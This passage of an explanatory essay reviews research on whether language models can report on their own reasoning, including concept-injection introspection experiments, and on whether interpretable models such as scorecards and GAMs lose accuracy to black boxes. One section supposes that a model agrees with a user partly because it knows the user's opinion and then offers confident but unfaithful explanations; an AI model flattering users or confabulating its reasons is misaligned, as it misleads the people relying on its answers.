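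When models were trained to write better explanations, the new explanations helped weak models make predictions but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Can a model observe itself at all?

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which describes an experiment designed to distinguish real self-observation from a good imitation. Lindsey first isolated the pattern of internal activity for a concept. For example, to get the pattern for "all capitals", he recorded a model's activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

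Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and the commercial models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's own reply. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it described the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to write therefore depended partly on its internal state.

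*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews the follow-up studies and their objections. Models detect that something has happened much more reliably than they identify what it was, and an injection may just make a model more likely to answer "yes". Models also have trouble telling an injection from a strange input, so they may be detecting something odd without recognising that it is internal. But a bias towards "yes" can't explain how a model names the right concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that the model's reports changed when its internal activity was changed and the visible text stayed the same.

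So models have some real ability to report on themselves, but Lindsey, in Anthropic's paper, calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The models missed or misnamed the concept about 80% of the time, even with the settings that worked best. Noticing one strong, artificial pattern is also much easier than knowing which of thousands of ordinary influences determined an answer. Lindsey warns that even in the successful trials, the model may have made up everything it said beyond detecting and naming the concept.

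### What a user can conclude

A user can treat a model's explanation as an argument and check it. Carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, even though Haiku added the numbers another way. Similarly, a chatbot's reasons for preferring one contract to another may be good if they match what the contracts say, whatever caused the preference.

The explanation is much weaker evidence of why the model gave that answer, and if it leaves out a reason, that is even weaker evidence that the reason played no part. Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and says they think they were right, and the model agrees and lists three reasons. The list does not show whether the model would have agreed without knowing their opinion. Asking "did my opinion influence you?" only produces another explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary from run to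 run, so repeating the question may produce a different one.

The user can find out more by starting a new conversation and leaving their opinion out. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test. They found that Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" set how many different values the code could return, not the highest one. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They repeated each version because a single pair of answers might differ by chance, which is also a reason for a user to try each version several times.

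Ben could not do this with his bank's model, because only the bank can change his application and run it again. If the bank sends him the model's own explanation without running this check, neither of them knows whether the explanation is true.

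## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

If Ben's bank used a scorecard, it could tell him exactly why it refused him, and he could check the sum himself. The evidence is too weak to establish the usual objection, that a model people can follow makes more mistakes, though many researchers treat it as fact. If the objection were right, the bank would lose money and more applicants would get the wrong decision. Simple arithmetic is enough to test much of the evidence.

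### Breiman's dilemma

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, made the best-known statement of the belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a formula for how nature produced the data and estimates the numbers in that formula. The other treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for whatever function predicts best, such as a neural network. Breiman thought only 2% of statisticians belonged to the second culture.

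Breiman preferred the second culture but thought its more accurate models were usually harder to interpret. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest predicts better by combining the votes of many trees, but a doctor can't read fifty trees at once. Even so, Breiman thought it was a mistake to frame the matter as a choice between accuracy and interpretability, because models are meant to provide reliable information and a complicated model can do that too.

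There was evidence against the dilemma from the start. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, wrote one of the published comments on Breiman's paper. Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Hoadley had found that models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data. His "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

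She also argues, plausibly, that Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were unusually weak. A linear model represents the risk of reoffending as a straight line against age, when in fact the risk falls and then levels off. A GAM can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. Breiman's trees came from CART, an algorithm he helped write in 1984, which chooses one split at a time and never checks whether the whole tree is the best of its size. So the B applied to CART's trees, and CART may have missed better ones.

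### A chart without data

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its explainable AI programme with a chart of the supposed trade-off between explainability and performance. Across the types of model plotted, performance falls smoothly as explainability rises. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) reproduce the chart on the first page of *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* as an example of the belief they want to examine.

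Rudin points out that no experiment produced this chart and that neither axis has units. Drawing it from data would require choosing which algorithms to include, and comparing CART with a deep network from 2018 would confuse the effect of interpretability on accuracy with three decades of progress in algorithms. It is also easy to produce a downward slope by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse. These objections are correct, but they show only that the chart is bad evidence for a trade-off, not that there is no trade-off.

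Interpretability is hard to measure. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) propose finding the most accurate model within each limit on complexity. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost as the limit tightens, but its shape depends on how one measures complexity. In their example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight, with coefficients of 2.12 and −0.94 respectively. Someone who hears about height first sees the model's squared error fall from 2.04 to 1.13, and then to 0.25 once weight is added. Someone who hears about weight first sees the error rise to 4.74 before it falls to 0.25. The first explanation is surely easier to follow, but both are equally complex if one only counts variables.

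Rudin also claims that interpretability can raise accuracy. The DARPA chart compares models as if the data were fixed, but people working on a real problem keep correcting their data. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City's power grid. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read the team's logistic regression models, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

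This is good evidence that reading a model can help people fix their data. It is weaker evidence that the final model should be interpretable, because a black box can also be trained on the corrected data. Post-hoc explanations can reveal such errors too, as LIME did with the misleading words in the newsgroup data. Rudin reports that the most accurate models her team found were simple ones, but no parallel team tried to clean the same data with a black box and post-hoc explanations.

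### The best possible model and the one you get

The belief in a trade-off is partly based on a true statement. Dziugaite and her colleagues leave interpretability undefined and suppose that someone has marked some models in a wide class as interpretable. If training may choose only from the marked models, the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model in the whole class, because every marked model is also in that class.

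But a bank gets the model that did best on a limited number of past cases, which may not be the best in its class because it may have done well by luck. A wider class makes such a lucky result more likely. Suppose 1,000 useless models each guess ten yes-or-no outcomes at random. On average, about one of them will get all ten right, and training would choose it. With only ten useless models, the chance that any of them gets all ten right is about 1%.

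The error of a trained model therefore has two parts:

total error = error of the best model in the class + extra error from not finding that model.

Statisticians call these the approximation error and the estimation error. Restricting the class cannot lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error. Here are invented numbers for a simple class and a flexible class that contains it.

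| | Simple class | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model | 15% | 14% |
| Estimation error with a small sample | 1 point | 4 points |
| **Total with a small sample** | **16%** | **18%** |
| Estimation error with a large sample | 0 points | 0.2 points |
| **Total with a large sample** | **15%** | **14.2%** |

With the small sample, the simple model is two points more accurate, even though the flexible class contains a better model. The flexible model is 0.8 points more accurate when the sample is large. So interpretability can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it about the same, depending on the amount of data.

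A standard result in learning theory limits the estimation error to roughly

√(capacity of the class / number of training cases),

where capacity measures how many different patterns the models in the class can fit. If the errors in the table shrank at exactly this rate, the two classes would tie at 15.3% with nine times the small sample. The flexible class would reach its 0.2 points with 400 times the small sample. A hospital with 500 patients would then do better with a simple card, one with 4,500 could use either, and a national database of 200,000 would favour the flexible model.

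Real networks may not behave like this, since the formula is only an upper limit. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites work suggesting that neural networks often don't overfit even when they have more parameters than training cases. The limit is also much lower when the flexible class contains a nearly perfect model. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that the error can then shrink in proportion to capacity divided by the number of cases, rather than to its square root. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, that is 1% instead of 10%. A simple class with a capacity of 10 and no nearly perfect model would be at about 3%, so the flexible class would do better on both parts of the error.

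The simple model's advantage on small samples comes from having fewer models to choose from, not from being readable. The same argument would apply to an equally small set of models picked at random. Engineers can also restrict a neural network without making it any more readable, for example by penalising large weights. A fair comparison would therefore set the scorecard against a network restricted to suit the amount of data.

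### A crowd of good models

In the table, the best simple model was one point worse than the best flexible one. Nothing so far shows whether real gaps are that small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that there is often hardly any gap, because many problems have a large number of good models and some of these are likely to be simple.

Breiman called this abundance the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show it with credit data in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. One model, made of boosted decision trees, relied heavily on an outside risk score, and scrambling that variable raised its loss by 18%. Another model of similar accuracy relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries, and scrambling the risk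 score raised its loss by only 1%.

The argument from many good models to simple ones goes as follows.

1. Take a flexible class of models F and find the lowest error on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most θ higher:

   Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ }.

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within θ of the lowest. If the lowest error is 14% and θ is one point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 15%. The distance between two models is how much their outputs differ, and models a short distance apart are assumed to have similar errors. Let B be the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can be packed into the set, where a ball consists of all the models within a distance δ of its centre. If every model in the set has a simple model within a distance δ, then each ball contains a simple model,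 namely the neighbour of its centre. Since the balls don't overlap, the Rashomon set contains at least B different simple models.

A model with a single parameter illustrates this. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has used more than t per cent of their credit limit, where t can be any number. The simple models are those where t is a multiple of 10, so every threshold is within 5 of a simple one. Now suppose all thresholds from 37 to 68 have an error within one point of the best. Three intervals of width 10 fit into that range (37 to 47, 47 to 57 and 57 to 67), and each contains a multiple of 10, so at least three simple thresholds must be good enough. These are 40, 50 and 60, and the bank knows they exist before testing any of them.

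A small Rashomon set doesn't prove that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. If only the thresholds from 42 to 48 did well, the range would be too narrow to fit an interval, so the argument couldn't guarantee that a round threshold does well. But the range from 48 to 52 is also too narrow, and it contains 50.

Semenova and her co-authors give scorecards as a realistic case. The flexible class consists of linear models with any weights, and the simple class consists of those with only a few whole-number weights. They also work out what would happen if simple models were scattered at random. In a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple, the chance that none of the simple ones is good would be about 0.5%. They admit that this is artificial, since people don't choose simple models at random.

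Measuring the Rashomon set of a large network directly is impractical, so they suggest an indirect check. If several standard algorithms do about equally well without overfitting, the set is probably large, and searching for a simple model is worth the effort. The advice is sensible, but the algorithms could also perform similarly because they all miss the same pattern.

### Why noise helps simple models

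The argument depends on a large Rashomon set, and Rudin and her collaborators think noise often produces one. Noise means randomness in the outcomes that the variables can't predict. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one loses their job the following month.

Suppose a bank's best possible model is wrong about 30% of borrowers because of such events, and that this rate is the same for every kind of borrower. A second model disagrees with it about 10% of them. Among those, the best model is right 70% of the time and the second model 30% of the time. The second model's overall error is therefore higher by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30), or four points. Without noise, it would have been higher by the full ten points. For yes-or-no outcomes in general,

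extra error = share of cases where the models disagree × (1 − 2 × noise rate).

With a noise rate of 45%, a model could disagree with the best one about 10% of borrowers and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. More noise therefore puts more models within any given margin of the best model's accuracy. But two models with almost the same accuracy can treat many people differently, so the choice between them still matters a great deal to an applicant like Ben.

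*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another way noise can lead to simpler models, through the analyst's decisions. Noise makes measured errors less certain. If a model's true error is 5%, a measurement on 1,000 cases is typically off by about 0.7 points, and if the true error is 30%, by about 1.4. This makes it easier to choose a model that did well on the training data by luck. The analyst notices that it does worse on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one, so there is a fair chance that an even simpler model will be accurate enough.

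The team tested parts of this path by experiment. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex. When they added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good decision trees rose on average. They say the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

The last step has a gap, however, because a "good" model here means one that comes close to the best model in its own class, and the whole class may be poor. If a class contains only two equally bad models, 100% of its models count as good. The early steps also matter less as data accumulates, because luck plays a smaller part in a large sample. So the path explains well why analysts with a few thousand noisy records end up with simple models, but it gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a black box trained on millions of records.

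In her 2025 paper, Rudin uses noise to explain why researchers disagree so much about the trade-off. Some problems have almost no noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, has a fixed answer, and a flexible enough model can get nearly every case right. Deep networks dominate on such problems, which she says include vision and language. She says complicated networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. She found it disheartening to work on noisy problems while the field kept announcing better algorithms, when none of the fancy methods did better than any other.

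This distinction is helpful, but noise alone doesn't make a simple model as accurate as a complex one. The small network from earlier outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A weighted sum with a cut-off can get three of the four input combinations right, but not all four. If the combinations are equally common, its error is 25 percentage points higher than the network's with no noise, 10 points higher with 30% noise, and 2.5 points higher with 45% noise. A gap remains because no weighted sum closely matches what the network computes.

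Predicting the next word of a text is also noisy, since many words could follow "I went to the", yet large networks do it far better than simple models. Crook and colleagues think this is because large networks learn subtle dependencies between words that are hard to state simply. Even in a noisy problem like this, a simple model can match a black box only if a simple function closely approximates what the black box has learned.

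### Does every good model have a simple neighbour?

The argument therefore depends mainly on the closeness assumption in step 4. If it holds and the Rashomon set is large, accurate simple models must exist. Without that assumption, the simple models may all be in a part of the class where no model is accurate, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr illustrate in a diagram. They acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real algorithms and datasets.

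Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that shallow decision trees can imitate deeper ones and that trees can approximate any function. The second point is true, but the tree may have to be enormous. Crook and colleagues object that nobody has rigorously shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models.

A theorem about decision trees shows what the assumption depends on. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, fix a pattern to imitate and a family of simple yes-or-no questions that the tree may ask. Exactly one of these must then be true:

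- for some data, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the pattern;
- trees can get as close as one likes, but no limit on their depth can be set in advance from the desired accuracy;
- there is one fixed depth that is enough for any data and any desired accuracy.

Their examples use a disc on a flat surface, where a decision tree must classify points as inside or outside. If the tree can test only a point's height, it can't succeed, because points at the same height can be inside or outside. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, its tests can form a polygon around the disc. The polygon needs more sides as the data crowds towards the edge, but if no data lies within some margin of the edge, a fixed number of sides is enough. The general power of decision trees therefore can't establish whether a simple neighbour exists for a particular bank, because that depends on the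 pattern, the tests allowed and where the data lies.

Even the most favourable of these outcomes may not help a reader. The function described earlier gives 1 when an odd number of 100 yes-or-no variables are 1. A tree that tests one variable at a time can compute it with a depth of 100. Because that depth is fixed, the function counts as interpretable by Bressan and colleagues' definition. But the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, and if all inputs are equally common, any tree with a depth of less than 100 is right only half the time.

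The word "simple" in these theorems describes a class of models with low capacity or small size. Rudin uses it more practically, for a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Neither kind of simplicity guarantees that an applicant would understand the model. In the apartment experiments, for example, seeing the formula did not help people catch its worst mistake. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, caution against drawing large conclusions from such studies, because participants were mostly lay people recruited online who had never used the model before. That is a good reason to doubt that the results apply to doctors or loan officers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they apply to the public.

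### The cost of finding a simple model

An accurate simple model can also exist but be impractical to find. Dziugaite and colleagues use an example from a textbook. Suppose the correct rule is to refuse a loan when the applicant meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists, such as "a short credit history and a missed payment". People can read such a rule. But if RP and NP differ, as computer scientists widely believe, no algorithm can reliably find it in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows, even if the rule fits the data perfectly.

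The problem becomes easy if the answer is allowed to be less readable. Any such rule can also be written as a long list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three things is true", and a fast algorithm can find such a list. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are eight million possible conditions. The bank gets an accurate model quickly, but it is too long for anyone to understand. The long form also needs more data, because the number of cases needed to guarantee a good result grows with the cube of the number of variables instead of in proportion to it.

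Such results concern the hardest cases, and everyday problems are often easier. Finding the best small decision tree is hard in general, which Crook and colleagues count against the Rashomon argument. But Rudin and colleagues report that a recent algorithm found a tree with seven endpoints for the credit data in 8.1 seconds. They also report that other algorithms can list every good small tree for a dataset of reasonable size, usually within minutes. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong objection for tables of this kind, and a user can look through the list for a model that also makes sense to an expert.

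The main remaining drawback of interpretable models is the expert labour they require. Somebody has to clean the data, create meaningful variables, show the model to people who know the subject, and start again when they find something wrong. Rudin and colleagues agree that simple models are easier to check and use but "not easier to design". Rudin complains that few researchers learn how to build them because their training is in deep learning. In some fields, this work may not succeed. Crook and colleagues note that researchers spent decades designing variables by hand for images and text, with disappointing results, before neural networks learned better ones from the data.

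They therefore think the trade-off also involves time. With a fixed budget, a team may have to give up some accuracy or some interpretability, and with a larger budget it may be able to improve both. Delay also does harm. Suppose a hospital's present method causes 100 avoidable errors a month and either new model would cut this to 80. If the black box is ready in two months and the interpretable model in eight, waiting for the interpretable one would lead to 120 more avoidable errors.

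Crook and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison would give one team a year to build an interpretable model and another team a year to analyse a black box. Critics usually judge black boxes by explanations that software produced in minutes. This request for equal time is reasonable, but a year of study might still leave the second team with an incomplete explanation, whereas an interpretable model comes with a complete one. Labour costs are also changing quickly. AI agents like those that described neurons for Goodfire could presumably help to clean data and propose variables.

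### A problem of technique or of values?

Grote and Buchholz argue that in many cases there is no real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They say a trade-off is real only if the two goals can't both be met and neither option is clearly better, and that technical choices or a clearer statement of the task often remove one of these conditions. Many other philosophers have assumed that the trade-off is unavoidable and that only moral values can settle it, because a less accurate diagnosis and an unexplained one harm people in different ways.

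Grote and Buchholz follow Rudin in thinking that a short, interpretable list of rules can predict reoffending as accurately as a complicated model. For medical images, builders can design expert knowledge into a network, for example by making it compare parts of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned. Grote and Buchholz concede that "interpretable" then means something different, since the network is still deep. They think accuracy clearly matters more in the case of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them in the laboratory, so for now they can choose the most accurate model.

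They also say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict. A general proof is unlikely as long as people disagree about what interpretability is. But a gap in accuracy can be easy to prove for a particular class of models and a particular pattern, as it was for weighted sums and the two-input network.

Their approach works best where a technical fix exists or where one goal obviously matters more. AlphaFold fits because laboratory experiments catch its errors and its predictions aren't about people who need an explanation. Lending fits less well, because refused applicants want to know why and the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. If no scorecard could match the accuracy of the bank's best black-box model, someone would still have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for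 an explanation.

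## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

To measure how many extra mistakes a scorecard would make, a bank can fit a scorecard and a black box to the same past loans, then compare them on loans that weren't used to fit either one. Researchers have made such comparisons on hundreds of credit, medical and other datasets. The best interpretable models often come within a point or two of the best black boxes, and the clearest exceptions are datasets in which the variables interact strongly. Three cases did much to shape the debate, but all three are weaker evidence about accuracy than their fame suggests.

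### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another the difference was about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

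The reason came from a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent such patients home without the treatment that lowered their risk.

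The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could remove it, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight and change it.

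Twenty years later, Caruana and his colleagues fitted a GAM and boosted trees to the dataset on which the network had led by 0.02. Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The dataset covered 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and they tested the models on 4,352 of the patients.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
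| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The larger GAM has 56 terms, each a graph. The asthma graph showed the old mistake, and a doctor could delete or redraw that graph. Other graphs suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains those patterns too.

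On these patients, the interpretable model lost little or no accuracy. But the paper has no GAM result for the dataset on which the neural network had led by 0.09, so it doesn't show whether a GAM would have closed that larger gap. The case is better evidence that a high score can be misleading. The test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients, so a model that relied on the asthma pattern would do well on them. Deleting the asthma graph would probably lower the measured AUC slightly while making the model safer to use.

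### COMPAS and three rules

Rudin compared COMPAS, the secret formula that American courts use, with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

A program called CORELS derived the rules from records in Broward County, Florida. Like the method behind the sleep apnea card, it weighs errors against length, and in under a minute it could prove that no other list of rules scored better on that measure. On those records, the list's rates of wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly predicting none were similar to those of COMPAS. The first rule uses sex, which Rudin treats as optional, although people often say that the list uses only age and past crimes.

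COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if people enter 1% of them incorrectly, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is 73%. COMPAS may therefore do worse in a courthouse than in a test on clean data.

COMPAS's failure to beat three rules is weak evidence about complicated models, though, because by Rudin's account COMPAS is secret but not complicated. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes it as a complex black box, but experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning. The result suggests that courts gain no accuracy by paying for a secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin has better evidence for that in research on many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending, where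 interpretable methods were about as accurate as standard machine learning.

### The FICO credit data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released a set of credit records for a competition in explaining black boxes. Each record has 23 variables about a borrower's credit history and shows whether the borrower defaulted. The results suggest that a model can be both interpretable and accurate on these data, although the organisers believed that none could, according to Rudin and colleagues.

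| Model | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Single decision tree with seven endpoints | about 72% |
| GAM with 11 variables and no interactions | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

Most of these figures vary by about two points between test samples, so the order of the models means little, but there is no sign that the interpretable models lost accuracy. The single tree and the GAM did equally well, although the tree relies on interactions between features and the GAM has none.

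Rudin and her colleagues suggest that if interpretable models can succeed on data chosen for such a challenge, they should succeed on a much wider range of problems. But these data were probably an easy case for simple models. Every model in the table is wrong about more than a quarter of the borrowers, which suggests that much of what decides a default isn't in the data. According to their own theory, this kind of noise shrinks the differences between models. The data also seem to come from an unusually risky group of borrowers, about half of whom defaulted, so a bank's ordinary applicants may be different.

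### Tests on many datasets

A famous dataset may be famous because its result was surprising, so larger collections are a better guide to what is typical. INSEAD Knowledge reports a study of nearly 100 classification datasets, where models sort cases into categories. A simpler model was as accurate as a black box on almost 70% of them. It presumably lost some accuracy on the other 30% or so, which is too many for a bank to assume that a simpler model would be as accurate on its own data. The researchers sensibly recommend fitting a simple model first and using it as a benchmark for anything more complicated.

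Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves out of many small decision trees, performed best at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. The EBM had a slight lead on yes-or-no outcomes, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

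The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't measure how much less accurate they are than black boxes. But its results suggest that a researcher who compares a neural network with linear regression may blame interpretability for a loss that an EBM would have avoided.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new GAM against black boxes on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets with published results for about 30 other models. Their GAM uses smooth curves called splines and includes pairwise terms. It ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 on both yes-or-no outcomes and problems with several categories. They describe this as the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it. They did not tune the model's settings for each dataset, and doing so might improve its results.

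A rank doesn't measure the size of the gap, so the model in 11th place could be slightly or far behind the winner. The team also compared every model with a plain neural network. On average, the GAM was only slightly better than the network, and its results had a similar spread to those of the leading models. That suggests modest gaps on most datasets, though an average can hide large losses on a few.

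This GAM also includes every pair of variables, so with 20 variables there are 190 surfaces to inspect. Some of the fitted surfaces had pronounced bumps where there were no data, which a reader could easily mistake for real patterns.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

Benchmarks usually test models on cases drawn at random from the same data as the training cases. In practice, a bank may open branches in a new area, or a recession may bring in applicants unlike any it has seen. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated such changes by using software to search each dataset for a region that simple models predicted poorly when trained on the rest. They removed that region from the training data and tested the models on it.

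They compared their GAM with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, on 22 datasets. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On 18 of the datasets, R² fell less for the GAM than for LightGBM when the test moved to the missing region. The median drop was about 0.23 for the GAM and 0.37 for LightGBM.

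The average advantage was 0.247, and a resampling test gave a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would produce such a result. But more than half of the total advantage came from two datasets on which LightGBM performed very poorly. The median advantage, 0.12, is a better guide to what a user might expect.

The team thinks the GAM did better because its curves are smooth. Boosted trees predict in steps, so they have little basis for predicting inside a gap in the data, while a spline continues across it. If that is the reason, the advantage comes from smoothness, not interpretability, and a neural network might share it. The team tested no other black box on these shifted data, and left out datasets on which both models failed or both did very well. The result is good evidence that an interpretable model can outperform boosted trees on shifted data, but it doesn't show that interpretable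 models do better in general.

### Tabular foundation models

For years, boosted trees were the leading models on tabular data. Tabular foundation models are now strong rivals. The best known is TabPFN, a large neural network trained on artificial tables. A user gives it a new table with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes for further rows without any new training. It is even harder to understand than an ordinary network, because each prediction depends on the whole table as well as the row being predicted.

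*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks six models on how well they predict a number in datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten variables. A model that won on every dataset would have an average rank of 1.

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions | 2.26 |
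| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM (a spline GAM) with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

An interpretable model did better than boosted trees but worse than the foundation model, TabPFN. This weakens the argument that small samples favour simple models, which assumes that a flexible model has only the sample to learn from. TabPFN has already learned what tables tend to look like.

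The EBM in the table also relied on TabPFN. Jia and colleagues first fitted TabPFN to each dataset, then used a post-hoc method to find which variables it combined, and gave the EBM the combinations that came up most often. This seems a good use for post-hoc explanations. If one is wrong, the EBM may include a useless term and lose a little accuracy, but anyone can still see how it reaches its predictions.

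Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, went further and built a separate weighted sum for every case. Their method starts with one linear model for the whole dataset. For each new case, a foundation model selects the most similar past cases, and a second linear model corrects the first one's errors on them. Adding the two sets of weights gives a single formula for the prediction. Across 386 classification tests, the method came 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model it relied on, and beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 266 of them.

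A gap of 1.1 points is small, but the method is only partly interpretable. An applicant could check the sum, as with a scorecard, but couldn't tell from the weights why the foundation model chose those past cases. If the applicant's record changed, the model might choose different cases, and the weights would change. The applicant therefore can't use the formula to work out what would happen with one fewer missed payment.

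### Where the gap opens

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested linear models, GAMs and black boxes on six datasets, which helps show which kinds of data make interpretable models lose accuracy. The table covers five of the datasets, and its black-box column gives the better result of XGBoost and a neural network. The GAMs are EBMs.

| Dataset and measure | Rows | Linear | GAM | GAM with pairs | Black box |
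|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, error | 17,379 | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| California house prices, error | 20,640 | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality, error | 4,898 | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Adult income, AUC | 13,379 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 70,692 | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

On bike rentals, the plain GAM's error is about two and a half times the black box's, probably because the effect of the hour depends on the day. Commuters rent bikes at eight in the morning on a Tuesday but not on a Sunday, and a GAM without pairwise terms has to use the same curve for both. Adding pairwise terms halves its error. The remaining gap may come from combinations of three or more variables, such as the hour, the day and the weather.

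On the income and diabetes data, interactions add almost nothing to accuracy, and the black box is no more accurate than the interpretable models. Koike mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might change the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to reverse the pattern in the bike data.

A large sample does not by itself make interpretable models less accurate than black boxes. On the diabetes data, which have the most rows in the table, the GAMs did slightly better than the black boxes. Caruana and his colleagues also tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of hundreds of thousands of patients. Their GAM with pairs and the boosted trees had nearly the same AUC, about 0.783.

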